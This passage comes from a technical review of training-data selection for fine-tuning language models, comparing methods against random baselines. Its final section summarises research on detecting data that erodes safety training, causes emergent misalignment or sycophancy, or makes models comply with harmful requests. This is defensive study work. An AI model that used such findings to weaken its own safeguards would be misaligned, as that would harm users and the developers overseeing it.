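| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

The largest proxies did almost as well as the full model, and sometimes better. The smallest proxies also beat the ready-made models, but only the Qwen3 proxy was smaller than the ready-made model it beat, and it won by 0.4 points. The main comparisons have no random baseline, so they show how well a proxy replaces the full model but not whether either was worth running.

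#### Reusing old gradients

Su and colleagues reduce the number of recomputations. They kept the candidates' gradients from one checkpoint and compared them with fresh query gradients from 40 training steps later. The ranking of the whole pool hardly changed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but the top tenth missed 10 to 22% of the examples that full recomputation would have chosen. Their method, CDIS, concentrates the new work near the top of the ranking:

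1. Score every candidate using its old gradient and the new query gradients.
2. Recompute the gradients of the top 30%, if the aim is to select 10%.
3. Fit a straight line that converts old scores to new ones for these candidates, and use it to adjust the scores of the rest.
4. Check the rank correlation between old and new scores in the recomputed group. If it is below about 0.75, recompute more gradients.

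In all seven settings tested, this method selected exactly the same top tenth of examples as full recomputation. It saves computation only from the second round onward, because the first round needs a gradient for every example. Two rounds take an average of 1.3 gradients per example instead of 2, and four rounds take 1.9 instead of 4.

Their accuracy test also shows the risk of ranking without quotas. The pool was half GSM8K problems and half general instructions, and the target was GSM8K. The 1,000 top-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems with short prompts. Qwen3-4B solved 26.3% of the test after training on them, compared with 38.9% after training on random examples. With equal quotas for the two sources and for four bands of prompt length, accuracy rose to 55.3% with full recomputation and 51.0% with CDIS. Retraining on an identical selection could change accuracy by as much as 8.9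 points, so the size of CDIS's loss is uncertain, though it scored lower in every retraining pair.

#### Sampling from clusters

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterUCB*, calculate influence for fewer candidates. They sort the pool into 150 clusters of examples with similar gradients, which should also have similar influence. At each later checkpoint, they calculate influence for only 20% of the pool, using the results so far to decide which clusters to sample next (a multi-armed bandit problem).

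The method first takes 5% of its draws from across all the clusters. Each later draw comes from the cluster whose scores so far have the highest sum of mean and standard deviation. Suppose cluster A's scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and cluster B's have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The sum is 0.12 for A and 0.14 for B, so the next draw comes from B, where the wider spread makes a few very high scores more likely.

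This table gives Llama 2 7B's average score on four tests after training on 5% of a pool of about 408,000 examples:

| Selection method | Share of pool scored at each checkpoint | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 32.5 |
| LESS | 100% | 36.3 |
| LESS on a random fifth of the pool | 20% | 34.6 |
| LESS with ClusterUCB | 20% | 36.8 |
| New selection every epoch | 100% | 38.0 |
| New selection every epoch, with ClusterUCB | 20% after the first epoch | 37.6 |

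Neither version with ClusterUCB lost more than half a point. But ClusterUCB saves less computation than the 20% suggests, because the clustering needs a gradient for every example. With four checkpoints, LESS with ClusterUCB takes 1.8 gradients per example instead of 4. Selecting again each epoch takes 1.6, because the first selection can reuse the clustering gradients.

### Scoring once or throughout training

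Scores become outdated during training because an example's influence depends on what the model has already learned. In one of Su and colleagues' runs, selecting with old gradients found 86% of the right examples after 40 training steps and 69% after 240. Gradients from early in training became outdated faster. After 80 steps, selecting with them found only 60% of the right examples, compared with 74% for gradients computed somewhat later.

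Reselecting data each epoch beat LESS by 1.7 points in the table above, although both methods went through the pool four times. LESS combines its four sets of scores into one fixed selection. In a programming test with Qwen2.5-3B, reselecting each epoch scored 40.0, random selection scored 38.4, and LESS scored 36.9.

#### Losses from the training run

Rescoring the whole pool after every epoch is expensive, but training already produces a loss for each example it uses. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, use these losses to update an example's score $u$:

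$$u_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,(\ell + \Delta) + b\, u_{\text{old}}$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the latest loss, $\Delta$ is the estimated change in loss from the next update, and $b$ controls the weight of the old score. With an old score of 2.0, a loss of 1.6, an estimated change of −0.2 and $b = 0.5$, the new score is 1.7. A bandit rule picks promising clusters, and the method takes the highest-scoring examples from them.

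Lin and colleagues report that LEAD, using 2.5% of the data, outperforms other methods by 6.1 to 10.8% on average and shortens total training time by a factor of 5 to 10. LEAD still needs some scoring in advance because it clusters examples partly by instruction-following difficulty. Lin and colleagues estimate that one round of such scoring takes about 98 GPU-hours for 600,000 examples.

A much smaller model can also guide each new round of selection. In *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning*, this approach matched or beat random selection for Llama 3 8B on a range of benchmarks, with fewer training examples. The gain is modest, but selection took negligible compute. *GRACE* (2026) uses a graph of similar examples to update its subset during training, and reports better results and efficiency than its baselines on three models.

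#### Each batch as its own validation set

Selection can also take place within a training step, where the training program draws a batch of candidates and updates the model on only some of them. One approach, gradient matching, keeps a weighted subset whose combined gradient is as close as possible to the batch average. At best, this gives the same update as training on the whole batch.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, trace the problem to comparing each example with an average that includes the example itself. Their method, LOOM, leaves it out. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$, it measures how well example $j$ agrees with the others:

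$$c_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

Suppose three examples have the gradient $(1,0)$ and a mislabelled fourth has $(0,4)$. If we score each example by the dot product of its gradient with the average of all four, the fourth scores 4 and the others 0.75 each, because the average includes the fourth's own long gradient. If we leave each example out of the average used to score it, the fourth scores 0 and the others 0.67 each. LOOM then adds examples one at a time, accounting for overlap with those already chosen, and gives each a weight.

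The researchers kept 64 of 128 candidates at each step and trained separate models for four tasks. These are average scores:

| Examples used in each update | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Half, by ordinary gradient matching (GradMatch) | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| Half, by gradients of a few validation examples (GREATS) | 54.6 | 68.9 |
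| Half, by LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

LOOM still computes a gradient for every candidate, so each step took about 5% longer than in ordinary training. It saved time overall because it needed fewer steps. With Llama, it reached the whole-batch run's final accuracy in 60% of the time.

Dropping half a batch helps only if some examples are much noisier than others. In the paper's simplified model, an example's signal-to-noise ratio compares the gradient it shares with the rest of the data to its own random deviation. The best half, suitably weighted, beats the whole batch when its mean ratio is more than twice the harmonic mean of all the ratios. For ratios of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the best half has a mean of 4, which is above the threshold of 3.2, so using half is better. For 2, 2, 1 and 1, its mean of 2 is below the threshold of about 2.67, so using the whole batch is better. Discarding examples isn't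 essential, since keeping all 128 with LOOM's weights scored 56.6 on Llama.

LOOM assumes that the batch represents the target. When the pool was a general mixture and the target was TyDiQA, GREATS did better than LOOM because its validation examples contained information that the pool lacked. LOOM may also treat rare but valid material, such as a minority dialect, as noise.

### Choosing by pool, tasks and model size

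A developer can estimate how much compute a method needs before committing to it by timing scoring and training on a thousand examples and scaling up to the pool. Yin and Rush's results suggest a limit on gradient scoring of about a fifth of a training epoch per model. Perplexity, RDS+ and LESSER's output-layer gradients each take one forward pass, but perplexity did worse than random selection on the large pools that Ivison and colleagues tested, so the other two are better first choices. In that study, RDS+ became a better use of compute than random selection at about 326,000 selected examples. Active preference learning has a similar compute overhead, which a developer has to weigh against savings on labels.

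The thresholds in this table come from a few studies, mostly of Llama 2 models. They are starting points for testing selected data against a balanced random sample with the same total compute.

| Candidate pool | Target tasks | Model to train | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to train on in full | Any number | Any size | The whole pool, after removing errors |
| Too large to train on in full | No specific target | Any size | Balanced random sample |
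| Too large to train on in full | One to four | Less than 5 times the scoring model | BM25 or a small embedding model |
| Too large to train on in full | One to four | 5 to 10 times the scoring model | RDS+ or output-layer gradients |
| Too large to train on in full | One to four | More than 10 times the scoring model | LESS, with gradients from the smaller model |
| Fixed, with reusable gradients | 10 to 20 or more | 7 to 13 billion parameters | LESS, with one set of gradients for all tasks |
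| Several pools, or one that changes often | One to four | Any size | BM25 or a small embedding model, then TACS |
| Millions of examples, over 300,000 to be selected | Several, for one general model | About 7 billion parameters | RDS+ |
| Drawn from the target task, with noisy answers | One | Up to 8 billion parameters, with LoRA | LOOM |

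## Whether selected data helps on other pools, tasks and models

A selection method can work well on the pool and benchmark its developers used but fail on others. To check for this, two groups reran published methods under new conditions and compared the selected data with random samples of the same size.

### Four pools and four evaluations

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2025) compared four methods of selecting data to improve general instruction following: ChatGPT grading in the style of AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and taking the longest answers. They selected 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Dolly (15,000 examples written by people), Alpaca (52,000 written by language models), Evol-Instruct (196,000 also written by language models) and FLAN (88,000 taken from existing language tasks). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each selection and on three random samples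 of each size.

On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Some of this reversal may be noise. The win rates were measured on 300 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and any two selections of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least half of their examples.

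Results also varied by benchmark. With 1,000 training examples, scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were weakly correlated at best, and with 10,000 the correlation was almost negative. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which answer follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat training on either random or selected subsets. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that, on a different pool, IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on BBH.

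The selected examples did have some value. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the four methods had chosen, and these samples did worse than the methods' selections in most tests. But an ordinary random sample also contains some of the good examples, and it costs almost nothing to draw. For Alpaca, scoring cost about $13 with ChatGPT, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD, while training on the full pool cost $16.

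The study used one base model, from early 2023, and had no human ratings. The researchers didn't tune each method's settings for each pool, though doing so might have improved the results. They also left out methods that use a query set, and suggest that selection may be more reliable when the target task is known.

### Six methods on larger pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of LESS, used two larger pools in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations. They tested LESS, IFD, SelectIT and three other methods. The first of these three keeps the examples with the highest loss. The second, DiverseEvol, trains the model in rounds, each time adding the examples least like those already chosen. The third, ZIP, looks for a set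 that a compression program can't shrink much, which means its examples repeat little.

The table shows average scores after training on 10,000 examples. The average covers BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and two versions of the IFEval score, so IFEval makes up a third of it.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama 3 8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
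| None | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Random, average of five | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
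| By length, within clusters | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

The six methods produced 24 results. Five were above the best of the five random runs, nine were within the random range, and ten were below the worst. A method equivalent to random selection would beat all five random runs about one time in six, or four times in 24, and would lose to all five equally often. Five wins is close to the number expected by chance, but ten losses is much higher.

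DiverseEvol may be an exception. With Qwen2, it beat all five random runs on both pools, and did so again when the researchers selected 50,000 examples. Its average lead was about 1.4 points, though nearly all of the lead on OpenHermes came from IFEval. With Llama 3, it never beat all five random runs, and on WildChat it scored below all of them at both sizes. Selecting the data took five to seven days on eight A100 GPUs.

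Xia, Yu and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no method significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. These tests were too weak to settle the question. They appear to pool scores from different tasks, which range from about 30 to over 80, so a difference of one or two points would be hard to detect. Testing the averages instead wouldn't have helped, because with one run of a method and five random runs, the lowest possible p-value from a rank test is 1/6.

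Choosing examples by length within clusters of similar ones beat the random average by 3.2 and 2.2 points with Llama 3 but made little difference with Qwen2. Long examples also take more compute to train on. On OpenHermes, the researchers also combined clustering with four of the other methods. Clustering raised the highest-loss method's score by 3.2 points with Qwen2 and 4.9 with Llama 3, which suggests that this method had done harm by narrowing the data. Even with clustering, none of the four beat the random average.

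Some of these comparisons were unfair to the original methods. LESS needs examples of a target task, but here its query set was 1,000 random examples from the pool. SelectIT used only one model to score data for Llama 3, and the study had to simplify DiverseEvol to fit it in memory. Three of the Llama 3 results for 50,000 WildChat examples are identical to those for 10,000 on every task, probably because of a copying error. The study left out judge models because of their cost and did not test RDS+, which did best in the larger comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

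The results also don't mean that a small random sample is enough. With Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the full pool beat the average random sample by 4.2 points. Most of the gap came from GSM8K, where the full pool scored 73.2 and the average random sample 57.2.

### Why gains disappear

Many methods first did well on small pools such as Alpaca, where wrong answers were common and removing them helped. A larger pool drawn from many sources may have fewer such errors, and ranking it by one score can remove whole kinds of example. *Rethinking Data Selection* reports that difficulty scores showed promise for smaller classification models but were ineffective for fine-tuning language models to generate text. Selection may also have little room to improve on random choice. *Random Selection Reveals Implicit Knowledge Consensus in Code Generation* found that, when a pool had several correct programs for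 each problem, picking among them at random was competitive for every model tested. *Train on Validation (ToV)* improved only slightly on random selection when the pool and the target examples came from the same dataset.

Some gains come from matching the style of answer that a benchmark scores highly, or from selecting data with a query set taken from the same benchmark as the test questions. These gains may not carry over to other tests.

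Developers also tune thresholds, numbers of clusters and other settings, often on the same tasks they report results for. The five random runs with Llama 3 on OpenHermes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If someone tried ten settings of a method that was no better than random selection, and the scores differed only by noise of that size, the best setting would on average appear 1.4 points better than random.

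Newer base models may gain less from fine-tuning because they have already trained on similar data. Fine-tuning on all of OpenHermes raised Llama 3's average score by 13.9 points but Qwen2's by only 6.8. Xia, Yu and colleagues expect the advantage of choosing data by length to shrink as base models improve.

### Skills lost while another improves

An average score can hide large losses on individual tasks. Qwen2 trained on 10,000 OpenHermes examples chosen by IFD scored 68.5 on HumanEval, about 6 points above the random average. But it scored only 56.7 on MMLU, compared with about 68 for random data and 70.2 before fine-tuning. On WildChat, DiverseEvol gave Llama 3 the highest strict IFEval score of any method, but a HumanEval score about 15 points below the random average.

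Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can erase other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, designed a method called GrADS to select data that causes less of it:

1. Train the model on the whole pool for one epoch. For each example, record the size of the gradient at the embedding layer, which converts tokens to vectors, and at the output layer. Add the two.
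2. Estimate how common each value of this sum is in the pool.
3. Keep the examples with the most common values, such as the top 50%.

GrADS is meant to drop examples that the model already knows, which have small gradients, and confusing ones, which have large gradients. Unlike LESS, it ignores gradient direction and uses no query set.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B on 20,000 Chinese medical questions and answers, then tested it on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice knowledge test, and on a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent.

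| Training data | C-Eval, all weights trained | GSM8K, all weights trained | C-Eval, LoRA | GSM8K, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 55.5 | 65.2 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 11.3 | 1.9 | 35.5 | 22.6 |
| Random half | 14.6 | 2.9 | 29.4 | 33.1 |
| GrADS half | 21.3 | 4.7 | 34.1 | 44.8 |

GrADS preserved more performance than random selection in all four columns, but the model still lost 44 points on C-Eval when all its weights were trained. Switching to LoRA made a much larger difference than selecting data. With all weights trained, the share of safe responses to ordinary safety prompts fell from 43.8% to 24.6% with GrADS and to 14.4% with random data.

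Some of the C-Eval loss is probably due to answer format. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 11.3 suggests the model often gave no usable answer. After training on the full medical pool, it followed the instruction to choose a single option only 23% of the time.

GrADS also improved the medical answers, measured by word overlap with reference answers. However, those scores are averages over three epochs of training, while the forgetting scores come from the first epoch alone, so the two sets of scores do not cover the same models. All random selections used a single seed. GrADS was not always better than random selection. After LoRA training on financial questions, the model scored 27.6 on C-Eval with GrADS's selection and 50.8 with a random half of the data.

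GrADS doesn't let a developer specify which abilities to protect. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, add a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. From these they estimate the Fisher information matrix $F$, which shows how much a small change to the parameters in each direction would alter the model's outputs. The best update is then proportional to

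$$-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the target task, and $\alpha$ depends on how much change the developer allows. Suppose $g$ is $(1,1)$, $\alpha$ is 1, and $F$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update then moves 13 times as far in the second direction as in the first, where the reference behaviour is more sensitive. SAFE-DRIFT picks examples whose combined gradients come close to this update.

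The table shows changes in score, in points, averaged over three seeds. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2.

| Pool and test | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: HumanEval (target) | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| Medicine: MedQA (target) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medicine: TruthfulQA (reference) | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| General tasks: IFEval (target) | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
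| General tasks: MMLU (reference) | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the medical test, training on only about 500 examples lowered TruthfulQA scores with every method. SAFE-DRIFT roughly halved this drop compared with random selection, but it also more than halved the gain on MedQA. Random selection beat LESS on all three target tasks in the table, though the IFEval differences are no larger than the spread between seeds. In a fourth test, on emotional support, LESS was slightly ahead, and scores on the reference tasks rose with every method.

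The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix some data for the old skills into training. In the programming test, SAFE-DRIFT changed the model's outputs on the reference prompts less than mixing did, and gained more on the target. But it had the smallest measured change in only two of five models, although its own estimate predicted the smallest change in all five. It may also fail to protect abilities that the reference set doesn't represent.

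*NADS* (2026) likewise selects data to reduce forgetting. In a programming test with Llama 3.2 3B, it preserved general ability better than random selection or selection by perplexity. Selection by perplexity beat random selection by 0.8 points on general ability and 0.1 on the target task.

### Judging a claimed gain

These checks are roughly in order of cost, so a developer can stop when a method fails one.

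1. **Test the untrained model.** Nayak and colleagues note that studies often leave this out. Every fine-tuned model that Xia, Yu and colleagues tested scored lower on MMLU than it had before fine-tuning, so the best selection on that test was only the least harmful one.
2. **Train on the full pool, but don't treat beating it as proof.** *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared 10,000 random examples with the full pool for two models and three pools. For one model, random data won on all three pools, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. For the other, the full pool won on all three.
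3. **Draw at least five balanced random samples, and train on the selected data at least twice.** With two runs against five, a rank test can just reach a p-value of 0.05. Three runs allow for more noise.
4. **Give random selection the same total compute.** Convert the cost of scoring the pool into extra random training examples.
5. **Try a second pool from different sources.** Keep the settings chosen on the first pool. Tuning again would hide a method's sensitivity to its settings.
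6. **Use a recent base model, preferably from another family.** Train it the way the final model will be trained. Diddee and Ippolito found that IFEval scores after LoRA training did not predict scores after full fine-tuning.
7. **Test on tasks that played no part in selecting data or tuning the method.** Include abilities that fine-tuning might damage and answer formats absent from the query set, and look at each score separately as well as the average.

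Suppose a paper reports that its method scores 52.0 with 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, while a random sample of the same size scores 50.0. Each figure comes from one run with two epochs of training. A developer runs the first four checks and gets these invented results:

| Training data | Score of each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Full pool | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 selected | 52.0, 51.1, 51.7 | 51.6 |
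| 10,000 random, balanced | 50.0, 51.6, 52.3, 50.9, 51.7 | 51.3 |
| 43,000 random, balanced | 52.9, 53.3, 53.4 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning clearly helps, since every fine-tuned model beats the untrained one by at least 9 points. But the paper's random run was the worst of five, and its selected run was the best of three. The difference between the averages is only 0.3 points. To see how uncertain this is, the developer computes its standard error from the variances of the two groups of runs, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and the number of runs in each:

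$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{3} + \frac{0.775}{5}} \approx 0.47$$

With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.9 to 1.5. The data are therefore consistent with no gain, and a gain of two points is unlikely.

The method also does worse than random selection at equal compute. It needs a forward pass over all 200,000 examples, which takes as much compute as training on about 33,000 examples for two epochs. With that extra compute, the random baseline can train on 43,000 examples instead of 10,000, and it then beats the selected data by 1.6 points. This comparison would not matter if something other than compute limited the developer to 10,000 examples, but the gain of 0.3 points would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

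## Removing examples that cause unwanted behaviour

The methods that find helpful examples can also find damaging ones. A developer builds the query set from the behaviour to avoid, such as answers to dangerous requests, scores every training example against it, and removes the highest-scoring examples. The filter may have to catch nearly all the bad examples, whereas ordinary selection can miss many good ones and still produce a good training set. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.2% to 90.5%.

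### What content filters miss

The usual filter is a moderation classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, point out that such classifiers cover only categories defined in advance. These classifiers also classify an example by its text, which can be harmless even when training on it does damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found small sets of ordinary-looking examples that weakened a model's safety training far more than random examples did. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce a general habit of complying, but have not tested this.

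Models fine-tuned on examples with a narrow fault, such as insecure code, may begin to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A filter that looks for harmful advice would not flag the code. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of the harmful answers that appeared after training. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, which is too close to the 50% expected by chance to make a useful filter.

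### Influence functions against hidden states

Li and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the harmful examples in mixtures like theirs. For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, they ranked the training examples by three influence estimates and by the similarity of hidden states. For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the percentage of the time that the top-ranked example was harmful and the percentage of the 20 harmful examples that were in the top 20. The last row shows what a random order would give.

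| Method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 / 65.4 | 29.2 / 32.8 | 0.1 / 13.4 |
| Influence function, repeated products | 95.0 / 65.5 | 40.8 / 33.8 | 0.3 / 14.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 / 58.8 | 52.5 / 24.0 | 7.3 / 13.6 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 97.5 / 97.9 | 97.5 / 49.7 | 97.7 / 51.3 |
| Random order | 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 | 8 / 8 |

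In the 8% mixture, no influence method ranked a harmful example first more often than chance would. Hidden-state similarity nearly always did, but about half of its top 20 were harmless. With Mistral 7B, it ranked a harmful example first 96.0% of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples, so finding one harmful example is much easier than finding them all.

The test treats the harmful examples as the right answers without retraining to check which examples mattered most. This is reasonable here because the harmless examples alone hardly changed the model's safety. Li and colleagues did retrain in a separate test, and on two of three text datasets, examples chosen by hidden-state similarity produced better models than examples chosen by influence.

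They propose three causes for the failure:

- **Approximation error.** If the loss is flat in most directions, the damped inverse Hessian is close to a constant times the identity matrix, and the method reduces to a dot product. This fits the similar results in the first two rows. The argument does not hold for the few steep directions, however. With damping of 0.1, the inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 and a direction with curvature 10 by only 0.1.
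- **Uncertain convergence.** It is hard to establish whether fine-tuning has reached the minimum that the formula requires. The accuracy of the influence methods was unstable from one checkpoint to another, while that of hidden-state similarity stayed high.
- **Parameters and behaviour.** Harmful and harmless data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data removed the safeguards. Li and colleagues consider this the most fundamental cause. Equal distances don't prove it, though, because the formula multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient and so takes direction into account.

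The bias of plain dot products towards examples with large gradients may also have contributed.

### Better estimators, tested by retraining

Later tests have been harder in some ways. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Attribution methods did much worse when the pool also contained refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples except in their answers. In some tests, ordinary classifiers matched or beat attribution.

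In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. They sampled ten answers to each test question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its safety grade was above or below the average for that question. This cancels features that all the answers share, such as being advice in English. They then tested each filter by retraining Olmo 3 7B twelve times.

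After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a moderation classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence estimates therefore contain information about which examples cause misalignment, but low-influence examples are not safe. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

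In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Filtering by EK-FAC still worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard. A score that identifies bad examples more accurately therefore does not always lead to a better trained model.

Reddy and colleagues applied gradient screening to the whole Tulu 3 dataset. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of Qwen3 0.6B and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the most similar 20% of the dataset. The table shows the success rate (%), averaged over three training runs, of an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

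| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% removed by the new gradient screen | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

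The new screen did best on every model and mostly preserved other abilities. Against a second attack, which builds up over several turns of conversation, it lowered the success rate by only 3 to 7 points compared with training on the full dataset.

A small Qwen model selected the data for all four models, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. Selection may transfer between models more easily when the task is to find broad groups of risky examples in a mixed dataset than when it is to rank examples that are all bad.

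### Persona vectors and probes

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find it, one has the model write answers that show the trait and answers that do not, averages the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, score a training example by comparing its answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

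$$\text{score}(x,y) = v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ is the average hidden state over an answer. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 2.0 on $v$, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 1.8. A second training answer has 1.5, and the model's own answer has −0.5. The scores are 0.2 and 2.0, so the second example ranks higher because it would push the model further from its present behaviour. Ranking by $v \cdot a(x,y)$ alone would reverse the order, but it doesn't require the model to generate an answer to every prompt.

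In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed these methods on 1,000 examples. The shorter score took 57 seconds, the full score 142, and an influence function 1,161, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. They also built a slower hybrid, which estimates an example's influence on the projection along $v$ instead of on the loss. The hybrid was best at finding the examples whose removal reduced a trait. The fast scores did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as bad medical advice resembles malice. On mathematics problems with wrong solutions, the shorter score sometimes failed completely.

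They also tried the methods on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Fine-tuning on all of them raised a malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% rated safest by the shorter score raised malice to just 0.8, and the model was equally good at conversation. Part of the difference may come from training on less data, since malice rose with the amount of data used.

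The choice of layer also matters. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescales a layer's weights and counts how many more or fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as how to "kill time", the model then refuses. It screens the data using hidden states from the layer where rescaling changes the number of refusals most.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extends the idea to preference pairs. The researchers found that DPO had made Olmo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests when the request included an instruction about format or length. For each of 150 prompts where this happened, they subtracted the average hidden state of the refusal given by the model before DPO from that of the answer given by the model after DPO. They averaged these differences to get one vector for the change in behaviour. For each training pair,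 they then subtracted the rejected answer's hidden state from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the vector.

Removing the 30,000 of 378,000 pairs that the vector ranked highest and then retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than with a judge model or a version of LESS. With far fewer pairs removed, both of those methods did better than the vector. In many top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, which suggests that the labels were wrong. Swapping the labels reduced the behaviour by 78%. Scoring the dataset with the vector cost about $30, compared with $320 for the LESS gradients and $500 for the judge.

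### False alarms

Rosser and Lee measured false alarms in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest, and retrained. One method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Another, "hidden-state shift", measures how far fine-tuning moves an example's hidden states in the direction of the bad behaviour.

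| Method | Harmful examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Hidden-state shift | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

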